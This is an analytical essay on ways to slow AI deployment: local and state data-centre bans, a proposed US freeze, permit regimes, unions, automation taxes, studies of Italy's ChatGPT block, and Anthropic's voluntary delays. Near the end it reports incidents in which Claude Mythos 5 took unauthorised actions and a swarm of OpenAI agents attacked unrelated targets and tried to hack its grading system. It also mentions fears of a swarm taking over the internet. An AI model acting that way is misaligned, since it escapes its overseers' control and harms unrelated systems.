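Opponents of AI in the United States have had most of their success in blocking the construction of data centres. This slows deployment only indirectly, by limiting the computing capacity available to AI systems. Governments can also require permission to use AI in particular places or for particular purposes, and unions, courts and tax authorities can make it harder or more expensive to replace workers. These other measures more directly address the harms that could destabilise a society, but governments have found them harder to adopt and keep.

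### Bans and pauses on data centres

A local moratorium, or temporary ban, usually stops officials from issuing permits while planners write new rules. Baltimore County's council voted unanimously in February 2026 to pause data-centre permits until the end of the year at the latest, and gave its planning board until 1 October to submit a study (S&P Global, 2026).

A temporary moratorium can be enough to end a project. *LA-area city sees first voter-approved measure to ban data centers* (2026) reports that a developer in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, gave up its plans after the city council adopted one. In June the city's voters made the ban permanent, and only another vote can lift it. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

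On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against them in 40. This table groups the results that Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned most data centres, or only large ones | 12 |
| Paused construction for six months | 3 |
| Required zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
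| Refused permission for particular sites or projects | 6 |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Less changed than the score of 40 to 1 suggests. Nine of the votes are non-binding, and 11 of the 17 bans are in Ohio. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where many people already object, so the results are a poor guide to opinion in the average American town.

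States have been more hesitant. By June 2026, 14 had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Maine's legislature passed one for data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium. The order stops new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the electricity grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause lasts a year, CBS News reported in *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers*. Bisnow valued the affected projects at $10 billion in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

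### A national freeze as a bargaining tool

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a nationwide freeze. Their U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI servers typically need. Connected sites under common ownership would count as one, so a developer could not avoid the ban by splitting up a project.

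The freeze has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that require federal officials to approve AI products before release, protect workers from displacement by AI, and give the public a share of the wealth that AI companies create. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, win the consent of nearby communities, do without subsidies and create union jobs. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are therefore using data centres to bargain for limits on AI deployment. Preventing all displacement is almost impossible, but in practice Congress would decide when the conditions had been met, because it would have to end the freeze explicitly.

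Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A group of House Democrats called for its passage on 17 November, two weeks after their party won both chambers of Congress (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost its majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

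Even so, the bill is unlikely to become law soon. President Trump's administration wants more data centres, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Week's *The data center backlash* adds that many officials want a share of the $1 trillion that six technology companies may spend on data centres in 2027.

### What a limit on building can slow

Employers in a town that bans data centres can still use AI, because the servers can be in another state. New York's moratorium will therefore do very little to slow deployment there, but that was not its purpose. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes the November results as an expression of anger over utility costs and pollution.

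The federal bill would ban exports of chips and servers for AI use to countries without comparable laws, to keep computing from moving abroad. This could slow construction in countries that rely on American technology, but China makes its own chips, and its companies might gain ground while American ones waited.

A worldwide freeze would still be a blunt way to prevent harm. Suppose an hour on a server costs $2. A firm uses it for clerical work that would otherwise cost $30 in wages, while a student who wants help with chemistry would pay at most $4. If a shortage of computing raises the price to $5, the student stops and the firm continues. The most profitable uses survive, and replacing paid workers may well be one of them.

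A freeze on building data centres is blunt, but it is easier to enforce than a rule on AI in hiring, because inspectors can find a 100-megawatt building more easily than they can tell whether an employer used AI to reject a job application. A freeze also slows harms that no regulator has foreseen, and it gives legislators time to write more precise rules, though they may not use it.

### Permission to use AI

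Driverless taxis are easier to limit than chatbots because they have to operate where their customers are. In California, a company needs permits from the state's motor vehicle department to drive without a human at the wheel, and from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour.

That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business the following year. California did not ban the technology, and Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities.

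Regulators there were judging safety rather than drivers' livelihoods. Other governments have given jobs more weight. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would put drivers out of work. In New York, Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited driverless taxi services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature.

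The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI by purpose. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a public benefit. Companies that supply high-risk systems must assess the systems' dangers, check the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Rules like these might have helped in the Dutch childcare scandal, in which reviewers had no explanation of why the model had flagged a family.

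The EU AI Act does not limit how many workers a firm may replace or how fast. It slows deployment only to the extent that compliance takes time. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026, after companies complained that technical standards were not ready. The rules are now due to apply from December 2027 for most of these uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

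The delay will matter even after the rules take effect, because systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their designers change them significantly. Public authorities have until 2030 to bring older systems into line. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to sell high-risk systems before the deadline, so postponing the rules can speed up deployment.

### Contracts and court rulings that protect jobs

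Unions can limit the replacement of workers by machines without legislation. Dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their new six-year contract raises wages by 62% and keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Port operators may still add partly automated cranes, but they have to create jobs alongside them.

Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that let studios use AI but barred them from treating its output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use it. Without the first restriction, a studio could have cut pay by generating a poor first draft with AI and hiring a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite. The contract did not guarantee that studios would commission as many scripts as before, and producers outside the agreement could still make films with AI.

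Both groups could immediately stop something valuable, either the movement of goods through ports or the supply of new scripts. A century earlier, Swedish workers also went on strike most where employers needed more workers. Workers therefore find it easiest to win a contract before a technology can replace them, and hardest once it can, when they most need the contract. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. People who have never been hired usually have no union to bargain for them, and American payroll records show the clearest decline in employment among young people looking for their first job.

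In China, the protection has come from labour law. An employer may dismiss a worker, with severance of one month's pay per year of service, if circumstances change so much that the contract can no longer be carried out. In a case that Beijing officials publicised in December 2025, a company automated the work of a man who collected map data, then dismissed him. Arbitrators ruled that the dismissal was illegal because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not a change of circumstances in the law's sense. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a man who checked the output of AI models. His employer had offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused.

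A Chinese worker who is illegally dismissed is generally entitled to double severance, unless they ask for the job back. For someone with ten years' service, that adds ten months' pay to the firm's costs. If AI saves 70% of the wage, the firm recovers the extra cost in about 14 months. The rulings therefore delay the replacement of long-serving staff more than they prevent it. The extra cost is only one month's pay for someone hired a year ago, and a firm that uses AI instead of hiring owes no severance.

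### Taxes on automation

A tax could influence hiring as well as dismissals. Chueri and Törnberg note that Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies in an October 2025 report, which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested a "token tax", under which the government might take about 3% of the revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use.

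A 3% tax on AI would raise money but hardly slow automation. In the example of the layoff trap, AI costs 0.3 of a wage per task, and the tax that corrects firms' choices is 0.315 of a wage, slightly more than the price of the AI. A 3% tax, passed on in full to the firms that use the AI, would add only 0.009. Firms would then automate 65.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%, although 35% would be best for them as a group.

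A token tax is also charged at the same rate to a nurse who checks a dose and a company that replaces its receptionists. A tax on each worker replaced would be better targeted, but officials would have to work out which jobs had disappeared because of AI. Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that large companies should report layoffs caused by AI to the government. That would provide some of the information, though a company could still call a layoff a reorganisation, or shrink by leaving posts empty.

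South Korea came closest to trying a robot tax when it decided in 2017 to reduce a tax break for investment in automation. The change only made a subsidy less generous, though people often call it the world's first robot tax. American states are taking similar steps with data centres. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, paused tax breaks that had cost the state nearly $1.6 billion in a year, according to The Week. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, planned to sign a tax on the energy that data centres use.

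The energy tax works roughly like a token tax, since every token takes electricity to produce. But Virginia planned to cap it at $600 million a year. If the cap applies to the state's total revenue from the tax, an extra data centre would not increase the total companies owe once they reach the cap. The tax would then pay for public services without discouraging further growth.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

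Nearly all these measures are too new or too narrow for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence on a sudden ban comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back four weeks later. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, which makes the block a natural experiment.

The first results suggested a sharp but brief disruption. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of their work showed no clear change.

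Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that finding with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT block. They found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software. Italians with newer accounts were about 10% more likely than expected to produce something in the first two business days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners may have wasted time on them.

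Four days is a short time in a software project, so a longer study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) examined 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT lowered developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners gained the most output from access, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both studies may understate the losses from banning AI altogether, because programmers could still use other tools such as GitHub Copilot.

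They could also evade the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after it began. That week, about 9% more Italians than expected used a hidden version of the Tor network, which also gets around online blocks. Many employers forbid such tools, so a block may restrict offices more than homes. That difference helps if the aim is to protect jobs, but not if it is to stop propaganda or fraud.

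The block led OpenAI to add an age check for Italian users and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data. A regulator in one medium-sized country won these concessions within a month because OpenAI wanted to keep its customers there. But the regulator had asked for changes that OpenAI could easily make. A demand to stop replacing workers would threaten the product's main source of income, and a company might prefer to leave the country.

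### Lost benefits and protected incumbents

Limits on AI can also lead to deaths. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers found that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in that result, but if the result is roughly right, a city that keeps driverless taxis out to protect drivers' incomes accepts some avoidable injuries. The city could instead issue a limited number of permits each year and use the fees to help drivers who lose work. More people would be hurt than under immediate adoption, but drivers would have time to find other jobs, and regulators could stop issuing permits if the safety record worsened.

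Existing companies may welcome some limits. When construction of data centres stops, computing becomes scarce and existing owners can charge more. If a moratorium raises the price of an hour on a server from $2 to $3, the owners keep the extra dollar, whereas under a tax of $1 an hour the government would get it. Licences can also reduce competition. After Cruise lost its permits, Waymo had San Francisco's driverless taxi market largely to itself. Large firms can also spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over more customers than small ones.

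A policy meant to prevent unemployment could leave fewer companies in control of AI, which is a serious objection for anyone who worries that AI will concentrate power. Governments can reduce the problem by taxing the extra profits, auctioning permits and, as the EU does, giving small firms simpler paperwork. But none of these measures lets a new company use computers that nobody is allowed to build. On this point, taxes and limits on particular uses are clearly better than a long freeze on construction.

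### Using unrest to win a ban

Most people who want to slow deployment hope to prevent mass unemployment and the unrest that might follow. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, suggest using both to bring about a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. They think humanity may need such a ban to survive, and they doubt that warnings from a small group of safety experts could achieve it.

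Sterri and Skjelbred build on a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that preventing every small AI accident might be a mistake, because accidents could persuade the public to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a useful accident would have to be frightening but not catastrophic, and might never happen. They argue that mass job losses are more likely, affect more people and are harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Unions could organise angry workers across borders, perhaps together with small businesses that AI also threatens.

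Sterri and Skjelbred think automation has to arrive as a sudden shock for this to work. They write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." If automation comes gradually, some people find new jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and those who lose out blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose taxes on AI, labour protections and even a basic income.

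They acknowledge that their strategy could raise existential risk. Experts who lose their jobs might be more willing to help terrorists. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who refuse to cooperate with other countries, and international tension could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. But they think preventing rapid automation is probably not feasible and could be dangerous. If governments banned deployment but allowed research, companies would keep improving their models. When the ban ended, employers would adopt far more capable systems all at once, causing more unemployment than gradual adoption would have.

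That last argument is a good reason to be careful about how any moratorium ends. A year's pause on chatbots in offices could be followed by several years' worth of layoffs in a few months. Governments could prevent this by lifting limits in stages, with an annual quota or a tax that falls slowly, so the argument does not justify sudden deployment at the outset.

Evidence from earlier technologies also casts doubt on whether sudden job losses would produce an effective movement. The labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 had little bargaining power, and the army put down their riots. In experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people who read that AI would replace workers became less willing to engage in politics. Unemployed people cannot strike, and unions lose income when their members lose their jobs.

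A movement against AI does not have to wait for mass unemployment either. American voters approved their restrictions on data centres in a month when unemployment was 4%. Most were probably thinking of electricity bills, and a local building ban is much easier to win than a treaty. But the results show that people with ordinary complaints can limit the industry through elections while their institutions still work.

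The strategy could still be worthwhile if a ban were valuable enough. In the made-up figures used earlier, a 10-point rise in the chance of high instability adds 0.05 percentage points to existential risk. If a successful ban would remove one percentage point of risk, that unrest would have to make the ban at least 5 percentage points more likely to offset the risk it adds, before counting the harm to people who lose their livelihoods. Nobody knows whether it would, and it could also make a ban less likely by bringing down the governments that would have to negotiate it.

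A ban on AI research would need inspectors, courts and governments that trust one another enough to keep their promises for decades. Social instability would damage these institutions and that trust, so a policy meant to protect stability cannot safely depend on institutional breakdown. The policy can still draw on public anger expressed through votes, strikes and lawsuits, because these need working institutions and can strengthen them.

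Honesty is also a problem. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that it would be hard to lead a workers' movement against automation after doing nothing to prevent it. They imagine one part of the AI safety community speeding up automation while another builds alliances with unions, and they leave open whether this could work without becoming public. If it became public, workers would learn that some of their allies had wanted them to lose their jobs, and the unions would have good reason to end the alliances.

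## Slowing deployment by the developers themselves

A company that develops AI models can slow their deployment without waiting for a law or a union contract. It decides when to train a model, when to let its own staff use it, when to sell it and what customers may do with it.

Delaying a model's training does not affect the public until the date the model would have gone on sale, and older models keep spreading in the meantime. Internal use counts as deployment, but it changes the developer's own jobs first. General release matters most for social stability, because it gives the model to employers, political campaigns and fraudsters at once.

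A developer can also sell a model but forbid some uses of it, as Anthropic did before the American elections of November 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of American conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and that roughly one conversation in 50,000 broke its election rules. Withholding the whole model to prevent those few violations would have been a crude remedy. But usage rules work only against misuse that the company can detect, and election rules don't cover other effects of deployment, such as employers replacing receptionists with AI.

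### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

Staged release, in which a few users get a system first and others later, became well known with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

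Those nine months gave outside researchers time to study how convincing GPT-2's text was and to build programs that could detect it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology to itself for much longer. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, either because the caution had worked or because GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage.

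OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost little money by delaying the release. Later delays were more expensive. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, as Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months before Claude came out and won most of the early users.

By 2026 the main fear was hacking. In April Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. A short delay suits that purpose well because flaws usually stay fixed.

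Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and safety work might not keep up. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

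He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

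On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced what Anthropic was doing by itself:

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better alignment, and protection of the model against theft |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters are good enough | Better filters |
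| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | Slowing the process by which AI improves AI |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and capabilities research is work on making later models more powerful. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release. The pause on general release has no fixed end and does not affect models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched three weeks earlier.

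*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. One reader, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a sham on this scale. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic and may be able to settle the question.

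### Six weeks of waiting, three days of delay

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put the training delay into its computer model of how AI development might speed up. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

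The effect is so small largely because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. A rough way to read the result is

days of progress lost = days of waiting × share of progress that stops

Losing two or three days out of 42 means that only about 5% to 7% of progress stopped.

The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if Anthropic keeps using it, because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the forecasting model behind Lifland's estimates, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

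These estimates are highly uncertain, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The figures for white-collar work are also for when AI *could* do the work, and employers may take years longer to adopt it. But if they adopt it quickly, even five months is very little time for an accountant who needs a two-year course to change profession.

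### When one company waits and its rivals do not

A developer that waits alone can delay the public's access to a new capability only until a rival offers it, so the delay is the length of its wait or of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its rival and holds back a model for six months. Employers and hackers wait two months and then use the rival's model. The company releases its own model four months after the rival and may permanently lose some customers.

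Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With leads this short, a six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic, but a pause long enough for a labour market to adjust would last longer than any lead. Firms that replace workers with AI face similar pressure from competitors. Competition among developers also makes the most careful company the most likely to fall behind.

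Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Quitting then looks like a bad bet. But Anthropic might not come first even if it stays. If its chance of doing so is one in three, the overall odds are

⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60% ≈ 67%

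if it stays, and 60% if it quits. Staying is still a mistake if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry and so lowers the odds by more than seven points. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but nobody has measured by how much.

His answer is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, and that its safety practices are still badly inadequate.

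Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delays, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that developers benefit financially from restraint, because investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost very little, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

### Shared thresholds and a lead to spend

If all developers had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers by stopping. Amodei proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies cannot easily arrange this among themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law is an obvious obstacle to rivals who agree to hold back products.

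In July more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. The competition problem is a fair reply to part of that criticism, but it doesn't excuse a company from delays shorter than its lead over competitors.

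Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over which models are safe enough, because the science of measuring these risks is poor. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials can check compliance with a cap without judging whether a model is safe.

Countries ahead in AI can also use the time their lead gives them to work on safety. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if those talks failed.

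### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

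*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges from the organisers: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause even if others did not, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected in October that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

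The charge that Anthropic dropped its commitments is the most relevant to deployment. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes the original pledge as a promise to stop building AI tools if Anthropic believed it could no longer control them. The public can't rely much on such a promise if a company can withdraw it when competition increases. The delays Anthropic announced 12 days after the statement are real concessions if it carries them out, but they are also voluntary.

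The signers all distrust one company's claim to be the safe developer. But some want to pause AI, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, belong to a movement that wants to build it as fast as possible, so the signatures don't show support for slower deployment.

### Jobs, information and trust

All four of Anthropic's November delays concern misuse, security or control of the models. They could indirectly prevent some shocks to infrastructure, since better filters and monitoring make a large cyberattack less likely. None is meant to give workers time to find other jobs. In September Amodei listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks. He also welcomed more time for public deliberation, but as a further benefit of slowing down for safety. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts".

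Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, as a framework for catastrophic risks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticised the company for concentrating on such risks since its first policy and neglecting harm from current AI. The *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) does count "democracy and global stability" among the company's goals, but such a goal doesn't establish when Anthropic would hold back a model.

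OpenAI once came closer to a rule like this. Its safety framework of December 2023 included persuasion among the dangers it measured and barred the release of any model whose risk remained high after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger a safety review before release. Both rules deal with public information. A comparable rule for jobs might tie the release of AI agents for office work to hiring figures, though it could cost a developer much of its income.

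Such a rule would also let a private company decide how fast a whole economy changes. Delaying general release can also concentrate power if the developer keeps using the model internally. If a company withheld its best model for six months while its researchers used it to build the next one, its customers, rivals and regulators would be working with tools six months older than the company's. Anthropic's 14-day wait narrows that gap by two weeks for capabilities research, but staff can still use the model for other work.
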